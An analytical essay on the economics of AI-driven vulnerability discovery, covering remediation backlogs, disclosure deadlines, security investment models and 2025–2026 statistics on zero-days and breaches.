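*Bugonomics* is a word for the economics of finding, proving and fixing bugs. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, use it to argue that language models mainly cut the cost of the early stages. They divide the cost of a campaign into generating candidates, validating them, showing their impact, preparing fixes, and reviewing and releasing those fixes. Leaving out the proof of impact, which not every fix needs, the cost of each accepted fix is

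(generation + validation + preparation + review) ÷ number of real flaws

In a hypothetical example, a model generates 1,000 candidate flaws for $10 each. An expert who costs $100 an hour needs two hours to check each one, and half turn out to be real. Each real flaw then takes six hours to fix and release, at the same rate. The total is $10,000 for generation, $200,000 for validation and $300,000 for fixing and release, or $1,020 per fix. If generation becomes free, a fix still costs $1,000. When people do most of the checking and fixing, cheaper discovery saves little on each fix and greatly increases the number of reports waiting for review.

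Much of that extra work falls on people who didn't ask for it. Pesoli and colleagues expect the burden to be especially heavy in open source, where automated tools can rapidly increase the number of reports without maintainers getting more time or funding to handle them.

In May, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the networking tool curl, spent hours checking five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos Preview and was left with one low-severity flaw. By November, he had received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 that curl had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity flaws and nine still awaited a decision. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources. This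 saves the maintainers some work but also lets attackers read the reports.

Duplicate reports add to maintainers' work. By October, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. In November it counted only 3,225, after it stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. Probably well over a thousand of the reports, therefore, were duplicates or were later withdrawn.

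### Flaws as a queue

Several papers from 2026 model unfixed flaws as a queue, like customers waiting at a counter. In Faghani's version, the change in an organization's backlog is

actionable finds − flaws fixed

where a find is actionable if it is real and worth fixing. The number fixed can't exceed the organization's remediation capacity, the rate at which it can check, fix and deploy fixes for reported flaws. When actionable finds arrive faster than that, the backlog grows.

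A faster search can overload a team that has plenty of capacity in the long run. In the earlier example of a program with 1,000 undiscovered flaws, better tools raised the number found in a month from 25 to 250 at first. Suppose the team can fix 40 a month, which was more than enough before. With the better tools, it receives more than 40 in each of the first ten months. The backlog reaches about 700, and clearing it takes roughly another four years, because new finds use up most of the team's capacity. (This calculation uses Faghani's equations but isn't in the paper.)

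In Faghani's model, overload also makes the team worse at choosing which flaws to fix first. If flaws arrive twice as fast as the team can sort them, the quality of its sorting can fall by half, which doubles the exposure from each flaw in the backlog.

#### Faghani's simulation

Faghani simulated 260 connected systems over 70 time steps, with AI speeding up the discovery of flaws by factors from one to ten. The connections were random, clustered with a few shortcuts, or dominated by a few heavily connected hubs. In every run, new flaws appeared, flaws were discovered and repaired, and break-ins spread along the connections. Faster discovery led to larger repair backlogs and more compromised systems, and attackers took less time to control a fifth of the network, weighted by the systems' importance.

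Two remedies were available. One doubled repair capacity. The other was segmentation, which divides a network so that a break-in spreads less easily, and which Faghani modeled by weakening every connection by 60 percent. With discovery eight times as fast in a network dominated by hubs, the averages over 32 runs were:

| Remedy | Unfixed flaws per system | Weighted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Double repair capacity | 0.33 | 0.66 |
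| Segmentation | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.34 | 0.62 |

In Faghani's figures for such networks, faster patching alone lowered the risk much further than segmentation alone, and adding segmentation to faster patching helped only slightly. Faghani nonetheless concludes that segmentation may reduce risk more than faster patching.

The data is synthetic, and Faghani treats the results as qualitative. A more basic limitation is that only known, unfixed flaws create risk in this model. Undiscovered flaws do no harm, so faster discovery is almost certain to make things worse. The zero-day model makes the opposite assumption, that flaws are dangerous only while the defender hasn't found them. In reality both kinds are dangerous, but the defender can at least work around a flaw that sits in a private backlog.

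#### Speeding up both sides

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws as a queue, in which each flaw stays until the defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. In the paper's example, five flaws arrive per unit of time, the defender can patch 2.5, and attackers exploit 2.06. If AI quadruples the rates of arrival, attack and patching, the distribution of the backlog doesn't change, but attackers exploit 8.24 flaws per unit of time. If AI speeds up everything except patching, they exploit 13.23.

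Under equal speed-up, the number of exploited flaws rises fourfold because four times as many flaws arrive. Attackers exploit 41 percent of them both before and after. This result depends on AI increasing the arrival of new flaws as much as it speeds up patching. If arrivals stayed at five while patching capacity rose to ten, the defender could patch flaws faster than they arrived, and most of the backlog would disappear. Whether AI-written code adds flaws in proportion to the speed-up therefore matters at least as much as whether attackers and defenders speed up equally.

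Spare patching capacity greatly reduces exploitation in this model. When 100 flaws arrive per unit of time and the defender can patch exactly 100, attackers still exploit 6.79, because flaws arrive irregularly and some have to wait. Doubling the capacity cuts that to 0.29.

Real patching times are also very uneven. Yun and colleagues studied 4,410 flaws from 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024 and found that very long delays were far more common than a standard queueing model would predict. Even when the average is two weeks, some flaws can therefore stay open for years, and attackers can look for those.

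In Cosandal and colleagues' model, the defender's discovery rate and its patching margin (how far patching outpaces new flaws) must both exceed the attackers' growth rate, or the expected number of exploits becomes infinite. A defender can narrowly miss this condition when both sides double their capabilities. In the paper's example, attackers initially join at a rate of 0.4 and leave at 0.25, so their numbers grow at 0.15. The defender's discovery rate is 0.25 and its patching margin is 0.20, and attackers exploit each flaw 34 times on average. If attackers join twice as fast but leave at the same rate, their growth rate rises to 0.55. Doubling the discovery rate raises it only to 0.50, so the average number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite.

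But the defender in that example has divided its gains badly, because its patching margin has jumped to 1.20, far more than it needs. Cosandal and colleagues prove that a defender with a fixed total to divide does best when its discovery rate equals its patching margin. Under their rule, the doubled defender would have 0.85 for each, well above 0.55, and the average would be finite again. An open-source project with hundreds of unread reports has the opposite imbalance and would gain more from help with fixing than from another search.

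### Automated patching

AI can also write patches. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced OSS Scanner in October, when the company had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. The free service periodically scans any open-source project that signs up. It sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes, according to Gooding's *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (2026).

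A good draft patch saves the maintainer from writing one, but someone still has to check that it closes the flaw, rather than only stopping the test case that revealed it, and that it doesn't break programs that rely on the old behavior. If a model drafts 100 patches a week and the maintainers can review 20, the project ships 20. VulnCheck complains that OSS Scanner shifts the work of validation onto maintainers, and curl's experience partly supports this.

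Automation can also help with review. A report takes less time to judge when it comes with a working demonstration of the flaw, a test that fails before the patch and passes afterward, and an explanation of how an attacker could reach the code. Pesoli and colleagues expect such packages to become more valuable as bare reports become easier to produce. Faghani also lists testing, deployment and undoing a patch that causes problems as steps to automate. A company can connect all of these steps for its own servers, while a volunteer who maintains a library can automate the release but can't control when users update.

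Defenders can sometimes block a flaw before they have a finished patch. Silvanovich notes that more vendors are experimenting with measures such as temporarily disabling the affected part of a program. Users lose a feature, but attackers can no longer use the flaw on any machine that receives the change, and engineers have time to write a proper fix.

### Fixed disclosure deadlines

A finder can pressure a slow vendor by announcing a date for publishing the details. Project Zero has done this for years. From 2021 it gave vendors up to 90 days to fix a flaw and, if they met the deadline, waited another 30 days before publishing so that users could install the patch.

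On November 13, 2026, Project Zero replaced its previous policy with a single deadline for publishing a flaw, counted from the day it reports the flaw. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets the deadline at 90 days for now, falling to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and 30 days on January 3, 2028, whether or not a patch exists. The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The team can make exceptions when publication would cause widespread harm that a delay would help prevent, and has made five in 12 years.

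The new rule favors vendors who patch early. If a vendor releases a patch on day 47, Project Zero publishes the details on day 90, rather than day 77 as under the old policy. A vendor who takes the full 90 days to patch no longer gets an extra 30 days before publication.

Silvanovich's reasons come from the speed of language models. Attackers are more likely to find the same flaw while the vendor is fixing it, and they can work out the flaw from the patch once it is released. An extra month of secrecy therefore protects few people. The team also finds several flaws a week in targets where it used to find a few a year, so it has little time to negotiate over each one.

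The zero-day model supports the first of these reasons. Suppose a program has ten flaws, each side has found five, and the defender has fixed four of its five. The attacker expects to hold 3.0 usable flaws. Publishing the unfixed one raises that only to 3.5, since there was already an even chance that the attacker knew about it. If each side has found nine, publishing one unfixed flaw adds just 0.1. Secrecy is worth less as attackers get better at searching, much as Rescorla's case against publishing flaws depended on attackers rarely finding the same ones. (The calculation assumes a single attacker. Publication also reaches people who would never have searched for themselves.)

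A deadline helps defenders only if it raises the share of flaws that vendors fix, and the vendors that Project Zero consulted weren't sure it would. Some worried that they would have to fix bugs with a deadline ahead of more severe bugs without one. Others warned that vendors who couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero chose to shorten the deadline in stages so that vendors have time to improve how they fix bugs and ship patches. It applies the deadline only to bugs it finds itself, which it describes as reproducible and serious. Silvanovich accepts that vendors may reasonably treat low-quality reports differently.

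## Whether defenders match attackers' investment

OD-scaling describes what happens when both sides invest more. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side has found five, so the attacker expects to hold 2.5 zero-days. If the attacker doubles its effort and the defender does nothing, the attacker expects five. If the defender then doubles its effort, the attacker expects none. The prediction that defense eventually wins depends on the defender matching the attacker's increase.

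In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone doubt that most organizations will match attackers' investment. They argue that reasoning from scaling assumes a defender who bears the consequences of its own security failures and can improve its defenses in time. Google and similar companies come close to fitting that description. Murphy and Stone call the rest "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and patch slowly.

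### How far behind the trailing edge is

The latest edition of a yearly British government survey, DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), shows little improvement except in two-factor authentication, which asks users for proof of identity besides a password.

| Share of UK businesses that | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| have a policy to apply security updates within two weeks | 32% | 34% |
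| use two-factor authentication | 40% | 47% |
| gave staff any security training in the past year | 19% | 19% |

Interviewers collected the newer answers between August and December 2025, so they don't show how businesses have responded to the AI models of 2026.

These averages mostly describe very small firms. Among large businesses, 90 percent use two-factor authentication and 84 percent train their staff, compared with 43 and 14 percent of the smallest. A small firm without an update policy may still be up to date, because many laptops and phones update automatically. But the recommended standard is getting harder for these firms to meet. On December 1, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organizations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

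Having a patching policy doesn't guarantee patching either. The credit agency Equifax had one in March 2017, when the makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. Equifax began patching at once but missed one old application, because it relied on employees to know what software each system ran. Attackers got in two months later, went unnoticed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had recommended automated patching and a full inventory of systems. Equifax knew about the problem and had a security staff, so a larger budget alone might not have prevented the breach.

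### The attacker's sums

A criminal who wants money has no reason to attack a target that costs more to break into than it pays. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, turn this into a formula. Let *c* be the cost of one attempt, *s* its chance of success and *G* the attacker's gain from a break-in. The attacker leaves the target alone if

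*s* ≤ 1 − e^(−*c*/*G*)

Suppose a break-in is worth $100,000 and an attempt costs $10,000. The attacker then skips any target where an attempt has less than a 10 percent chance of success. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the threshold drops to 1 percent. A firm with a 5 percent chance of falling to each attempt then becomes worth attacking, although its security hasn't changed.

The effect is larger for a small business where a break-in would earn the attacker only $5,000. If each attempt costs $10,000, attacking the business loses money even if it has no defenses. When the cost falls to $1,000, an attack is worthwhile if its chance of success is at least about 18 percent.

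Murphy and Stone say attacks were limited because people had to do much of the work, few people had the skills, and some of those who did feared arrest. They expect AI to weaken all three limits. Attackers can hand more of the operation to software, novices can get help with the technical steps, and investigators lose some of the human habits they use to identify culprits. The last effect is the most speculative, since Murphy and Stone also expect investigators to develop new methods eventually.

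Attackers have long hit small organizations too. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points out that mass attacks were automated long before AI. The malware Emotet searched victims' inboxes for unanswered emails and replied to them, and the WannaCry worm of 2017 spread by itself to between 3 and 16 million computers. In the British survey, 42 percent of the smallest businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, and phishing was by far the most common kind among businesses generally. Small firms did mostly escape attacks that take up a skilled person's time, but AI makes those attacks cheaper.

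### The defender's sums

The same survey helps explain why firms spend so little. Among businesses that had a breach or attack, the median perceived cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and the 95th percentile was only £4,000. The NCSC's founding head told Computer Weekly that companies, by and large, try to behave rationally, and a manager looking at these figures could reasonably decide to spend the money elsewhere. But very costly incidents are rare, so neither a survey of this size nor a firm's own experience is a good guide to its expected loss.

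Gordon and Loeb proposed the standard model of how much to spend in 2002. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, set it out with three fixed quantities: the probability *p* of an attack, the probability *v* that an attack succeeds given the firm's existing security, and the loss *ℓ* from a breach. If the firm spends a further *z*, the probability of success falls to *S*(*z*, *v*). The firm chooses *z* to maximize

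(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)) × *p* × *ℓ* − *z*

The first part is the loss that the spending prevents, and the second is its cost. Each extra dollar lowers the risk by less than the one before, so the firm stops when the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. For the two families of *S* that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best amount to spend is always below 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss *v* × *p* × *ℓ*.

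In one example from the first of those families, a breach costs $2 million and an attack succeeds half the time. Spending $100,000 halves that chance, and spending $200,000 cuts it to a third of its original level.

| Chance of an attack in a year | Best extra spending | Chance that an attack succeeds | Chance of a breach in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 20% | $41,000 | 35% | 7% |
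| 50% | $124,000 | 22% | 11% |
| 100% | $216,000 | 16% | 16% |

A firm that attackers rarely target is right to spend nothing extra. When attacks become more common, it should spend more, but in this example it still ends up with more breaches than before. In Gordon and Loeb's second family of breach-probability functions, once a firm has started to spend, its best response to more frequent attacks keeps the yearly chance of a breach steady. The chance doesn't reach zero in either case, because that would take unlimited spending.

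Firms with very weak security may have the least reason to spend. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) shows that in the Gordon-Loeb setting, the best investment can be zero for highly vulnerable systems as well as for very secure ones. If a hospital's network is so outdated that a modest upgrade would hardly slow an attacker, the upgrade may not be worth its cost.

#### Whether saturation can ever be worth buying

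Taken at face value, the model counts against OD-scaling, which requires defenders' investment to approach saturation. A firm that follows the model stops investing well short of that point.

But the 37 percent rule depends on how returns diminish. Ebel and Mitra report that later researchers proved it for any *S* that is log-convex, meaning that each extra dollar removes at most the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before. Garfinkel and Dafoe's border wall breaks this condition, because the last stretch protects more than the first. So does a program in which an attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose fixing every flaw would prevent an expected loss of $1 million, and fixing only some would achieve nothing. A firm should then fix them all if that costs $800,000, but spend nothing if it costs $1.2 million. Cheaper AI tools could therefore lead some firms to go from fixing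 no flaws to fixing all of them.

Ebel and Mitra give another reason to spend more on defense. Gordon and Loeb take the chance of an attack as given, but a profit-seeking attacker will leave once attacking a firm is no longer profitable, so the firm can deter such attackers without being impenetrable. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of doing this the "price of deterrence", and they find that optimal defensive spending is generally well above the optimum in the Gordon-Loeb model.

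AI raises the price of deterrence by making attempts cheaper. If a break-in is again worth $100,000 to the attacker, deterrence costs the firm in the table about $425,000 when an attempt costs $10,000, and $4.9 million when an attempt costs $1,000. The higher figure is more than twice what a breach would cost the firm. (With Gordon and Loeb's second family and similar numbers, the price rises only from about $240,000 to $565,000.) This kind of deterrence also doesn't work against a government that wants secrets or disruption and doesn't need the attack to pay for itself.

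#### Costs that fall on others

Firms also underspend on defense because other people bear part of the damage. Customers suffer when their card details or passwords reach criminals. After the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company, drivers across the American South rushed to buy gasoline.

Gordon and other co-authors added such harms to the model in 2015 and found, according to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), that including them raises the best spending by at most 37 percent of the expected loss to outsiders. Suppose the firm in the last row of the table, whose own expected loss is $1 million, also exposes other people to an expected loss of $4 million. The best spending for everyone together is then $607,000 instead of $216,000, and the yearly chance of a breach falls from 16 to 7 percent. Making firms pay for all the harm they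 cause would help a lot in this example, but wouldn't bring them to saturation.

### Chismon's argument about timing

A defender who is willing to invest may still be slower than an attacker to get any use out of AI. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued this in September 2026 in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. He started from security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that every problem in attack is technical and every problem in defense is political.

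*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the argument that automated tools do well when they get a clear signal of success. An attacker's software gets one when the exploit works or the malware contacts its operator. Defensive work often has no such signal. A failed attack may also do the attacker little harm, whereas a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was supposed to protect. Somebody therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarizing threat reports for analysts, and judging other uses partly by how far their effects reach and whether those effects can be undone.

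Chismon's argument is convincing for people who run live networks, but it applies much less to people who write software. A developer looking for flaws gets the same clear signal as an attacker, and can test a patch on a copy before any customer depends on it. Mozilla's automated search of Firefox worked this way, discarding suspected flaws it couldn't reproduce. The argument therefore implies a gap between finding flaws and installing the fixes, much like the one Project Glasswing ran into.

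It is also an argument about timing, not about where the balance finally settles. In its annual report, published in November, the NCSC expects the "structural advantage" to remain with defenders because they own their systems and can monitor and change them, but it adds that they will have to invest to realize this advantage. In the zero-day example at the start of this section, the attacker would have five zero-days for a period before the number falls to none. How much harm attackers do in that period depends on how long it lasts.

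### Defense on behalf of others

Many organizations don't have to match attackers' investment themselves, because others do much of their defending. Lohn points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that the target of an attack and its defender are often different organizations. Large technology firms fix the software that smaller organizations use, monitor their clients' systems and share what they learn.

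Firms can justify spending more on defense when they share it. In a group of 1,000 firms like the one in the first row of the table, each would have a 5 percent chance of attack and an expected loss of $50,000, and would spend nothing if it acted alone. If a single supplier can do the work once for all of them, their combined expected loss of $50 million justifies spending $2.1 million, or about $2,100 per firm. The chance that an attack succeeds then falls from 50 percent to about 2 percent.

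This works only where a single effort protects everyone. Fixing a flaw in a cloud service comes close, because the provider installs the patch itself. Software that customers run on their own machines is harder to protect. Two months before the WannaCry attack began, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used, but the worm spread through machines without the patch. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, had a simple fix that web servers and browsers received quickly. Owners of industrial control systems and other equipment had to wait weeks for the manufacturer's update, and some never got one because the manufacturer had gone out of business.

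Central defense therefore works quite well for a small firm that keeps its email and files with a major cloud provider, except against phishing and stolen passwords. It works badly for a hospital or factory with its own servers and custom software. Outside specialists can help these organizations, and 48 percent of British businesses have an external security provider, but each network is different, so the provider has to do the work separately for each one.

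Software suppliers also need a reason to spend on security. Only 22 percent of British businesses give security a lot of weight when they buy software, though 69 percent of large ones do. A supplier that sells mostly to small firms is therefore under little pressure from its customers to invest in security.

Governments can defend some organizations directly. Britain has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents that detect and block attacks (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). It will start with government and critical infrastructure, and commercial products for others are meant to follow (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, 2026). An ordinary manufacturer or charity can't rely on having this protection soon, and the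 NCSC itself expects significant difficulties in delivering it.

### What might force spending up

Murphy and Stone note that companies tend to increase security spending sharply after a successful attack. That may be enough for a large company that can survive the damage and hire the people it needs. But if many organizations are attacked at once, they will compete for the same scarce specialists, and replacing old systems can take years. In the British survey, 61 percent of businesses that had a breach or attack did something to prevent another, most often by changing staffing or training, a much smaller step than replacing old systems.

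Insurance could push firms to invest earlier if insurers refused to cover those without basic protections. About 47 percent of British businesses have some cyber insurance, but only 10 percent have a dedicated policy, and most of the other insured businesses have it as part of a broader policy. Among firms with no cover, 39 percent didn't know such insurance existed. Insurers therefore have the most influence over medium and large businesses, which buy dedicated policies more often and already have better security.

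Murphy and Stone prefer changing the law to set minimum security standards and let people sue a company that loses their data after failing to meet them. They expect this to work best on large companies with lawyers who watch for such risks, and concede that a small firm might not know about the rules. For small organizations, they suggest that governments provide or subsidize security audits.

Liability for software makers would have a wider effect, because one vendor's improvements protect every customer who installs them, even those who don't think about security. The British government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that insecure products cause. Such a law would help least with software that is old, custom-built or abandoned by its maker. An audit can find those systems, but the owner still has to pay to replace them.

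## What the record of cyberattacks shows

Attack records should show whether growing investment on both sides is helping attackers or defenders. In the zero-day model, as both sides search harder, the number of zero-days that attackers hold rises, peaks, and then falls. Nobody can count the zero-days that attackers keep secret, so researchers use indirect measures, but other factors also affect each measure.

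| Measure | If growth favors attackers | If growth favors defenders | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-days used in attacks | Rises | Falls | Better detection, attackers' needs, attacks that require several flaws |
| Share of exploited flaws that attackers used before disclosure | Stays high | Falls | Faster attacks on patched flaws |
| Price of an exploit | Falls, if demand is steady | Rises | Demand, attacks that require several flaws |
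| Breaches and losses | Rise | Fall | Reporting rules, more computers to attack, a few huge incidents |

Exploit prices are the hardest to use, because few sales become public and a broker's advertised offer gives only an upper limit on the price. The time from disclosure to exploitation is easier to measure, but the zero-day model doesn't predict it, because the model assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. A shorter delay means that attackers are getting faster relative to the people who install patches, which could happen on either side of the curve.

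The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit is a popular measure, but it can't show where the attacker's stock of zero-days peaks. The share falls from the start, even while the stock is growing. In the program with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, raising each side's effort from 1 to 5 increases the attacker's expected stock from 0.9 zero-days to 2.5, but reduces the expected number of zero-days per flaw the defender has found from 0.9 to 0.5.

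VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 percent of new CVEs. VulnCheck presents the drop from 1.9 percent a year earlier as a corrective to alarming headlines. But the number of flaws rose 15 percent, from the 432 that VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation* counted in the first half of 2025. On the rising side of the curve, the number would also rise while the share fell.

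### Zero-days in use

Google publishes the longest series of zero-day counts. It defines a zero-day as a flaw that someone exploited before a patch was public. The 2022 figure comes from *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (ThaiCERT, 2025), which summarizes one of Google's reviews. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026). The 2026 figure comes from multiplying out the monthly average in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026).

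| Period | Zero-days that attackers exploited |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 63 |
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 78 |
| 2025 | 90 |
| January to August 2026 | about 88 |

Google revises these numbers after publication. It first reported 97 for 2023 and 75 for 2024, then raised both as it learned of more cases, so the 2026 figure will probably grow too. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) lists the record as 106, in 2021. Charrier and colleagues call 2023 the record, so Google must have changed its count for 2021.

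The number of exploited zero-days showed no clear trend from 2022 to 2025, but in 2026 the average rose from eight a month to 11, a pace that would give about 130 for the year. Attackers also exploited more flaws that already had patches. Google counted 141 exploited flaws of both kinds in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

The number of exploited flaws rose from about 10.6 a month to 17.6. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) attributes the increase to rapid attacks on high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". This somewhat understates the role of zero-days, which account for about three of the seven additional flaws a month.

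VulnCheck's data suggests the opposite for zero-days. The table combines data from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), which covers 2025, and *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), and sorts flaws by when evidence of exploitation first appeared.

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day the CVE came out | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
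| 1 to 31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited slightly fewer flaws before disclosure than in an average half of 2025. They exploited almost as many within a month after disclosure as in all of 2025. This could mean that attackers are running short of zero-days, or that newly published flaws have become so easy to exploit that fewer attackers bother to look for secret ones. The share exploited before disclosure was 23.6 percent in 2024, so the 2026 share may only be a return to normal after an unusual 2025.

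#### Faults in the counts

Trackers disagree widely about how many flaws attackers exploit and how quickly. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck counted 495 exploited flaws, Flashpoint counted 239 in its *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had 82 on its official list. In data from the security company Rapid7, 71 percent of exploitation started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*), while in VulnCheck's data only about 39 percent of exploited flaws had been attacked by the end of the first month. A tracker's figures are therefore useful only for comparison with its own earlier figures, and only if its methods stay the same.

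A tracker that adds decoys will record more exploited flaws even if attackers behave exactly as before. VulnCheck, for example, runs decoy servers to catch attackers. In November 2026 it published a large batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a free program for managing patients' records, and set up vulnerable copies of the program in seven countries. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers went after five of the flaws within 24 hours. All eight flaws that they attacked over the next three weeks are now on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws, and none is on CISA's.

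Stronger defense can also raise the zero-day count. Charrier and colleagues note that several attacks in 2025 chained three or more flaws to get past newer protections on phones, and each flaw adds one to the total. Unnoticed attacks make the count too low. Most routers and firewalls can't run the software that detects intruders, so Google thinks the 14 zero-days it counted in such devices for 2025 are probably an undercount.

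All these lists count flaws, not attacks. A flaw that criminals used against ten companies last year and 10,000 this year appears only once, in the year someone first saw it exploited, so a surge of attacks on well-known weaknesses would hardly show up.

### Incidents and losses

Official incident counts are a closer measure of the harm done. Britain's NCSC dealt with 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. Pinsent Masons' *UK cyber watchdog sounds preparation warning after sharp rise in significant attacks* reports that requests for the agency's help stayed level over the same period. So either the attacks became more serious or the agency judged more of them to be serious.

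The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports a speech by the agency's head, Richard Horne, who said the rate had stayed fairly steady since October 2025. Horne also said that most of these incidents now came from foreign governments rather than criminals. This count can rise because a government decides to spy more, even if spying has become no easier. Ransomware was also level in late 2025. NCC Group's *Cyber attack methods evolve in November despite attack volume plateauing* (2025) reports 583 attacks worldwide in November, 2 percent fewer than in October.

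Financial losses would be the best measure, but a few disasters dominate any yearly total, and victims often keep their costs private. Defense has also begun to cause losses. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) mentions outages in the United States that seem to result partly from the rush to patch flaws found by AI.

### The claim that the balance rarely changes

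Maxwell Tabarrok and others argue that the offense-defense balance has rarely shifted, even though both sides' capabilities have grown enormously. The zero-day counts up to 2025 support this fairly well. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, reports that submissions to the US government's vulnerability database rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. Over the same period, the number of zero-days exploited stayed between about 60 and 100 a year.

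A flat record doesn't refute OD-scaling, though. In the program with ten flaws, the attacker expects 2.1 zero-days at effort 3 and again at effort 7. A researcher who looked only at those two points would conclude that nothing had changed, although the expected number rose to a peak and fell in between. This explanation for a flat record is possible but not likely, because real measurements would have to fall at matching points on either side of the peak by chance.

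Demand is a more plausible limit on the number of zero-days in use. An intelligence service that needs a way into three kinds of phone has little use for a tenth exploit, and each use risks exposing the flaw. The number in use could then stay flat while the number held in reserve grows or shrinks.

There are also far more programs than there used to be. If attackers still use the same number of zero-days, the risk to a typical program has fallen, which is a gain for defenders that the total doesn't show.

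The claim is still a useful starting point for forecasts. A prediction in 2020 that more searching would soon produce a flood of zero-days would have been wrong for five years. But growth in those years was gradual, whereas new CVEs more than doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. A steady record during slow growth is weaker evidence about what happens when growth is that fast.

### From record patching to a rise in attacks

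In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates. Martin reported on September 22 that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In October, Microsoft fixed a record 1,407 flaws in its monthly update, and still only one was a zero-day with confirmed exploitation, according to Schell (2026) in *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast*.

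Japan's figures had already started to climb. Companies there must report a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovering it, and Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) gives the number of reports that involved unauthorized access:

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
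| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

There were 1,256 reports in the whole of the previous fiscal year. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says many of the breaches are thought to involve AI tools, though the commission's table doesn't record how attackers got in.

The October jump in reports overstates the rise in attacks, perhaps by a lot. When a company hands its data to a contractor, both may report the same breach. On November 13, an attack on KARTE, an online service of the Japanese firm Plaid, led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If half of those companies filed a report, that one attack would produce more reports than were filed in the first half of October. Companies also report a breach when they discover it, which may be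 long after it began, and news of other breaches prompts companies to check their own systems.

Double counting is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Breaches at cloud services for businesses stayed below ten a month until the summer but reached 52 in November, counting only breaches at the providers and not at their clients. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) notes that the commission's figures leave out banks and telecom companies, so they may also understate the total.

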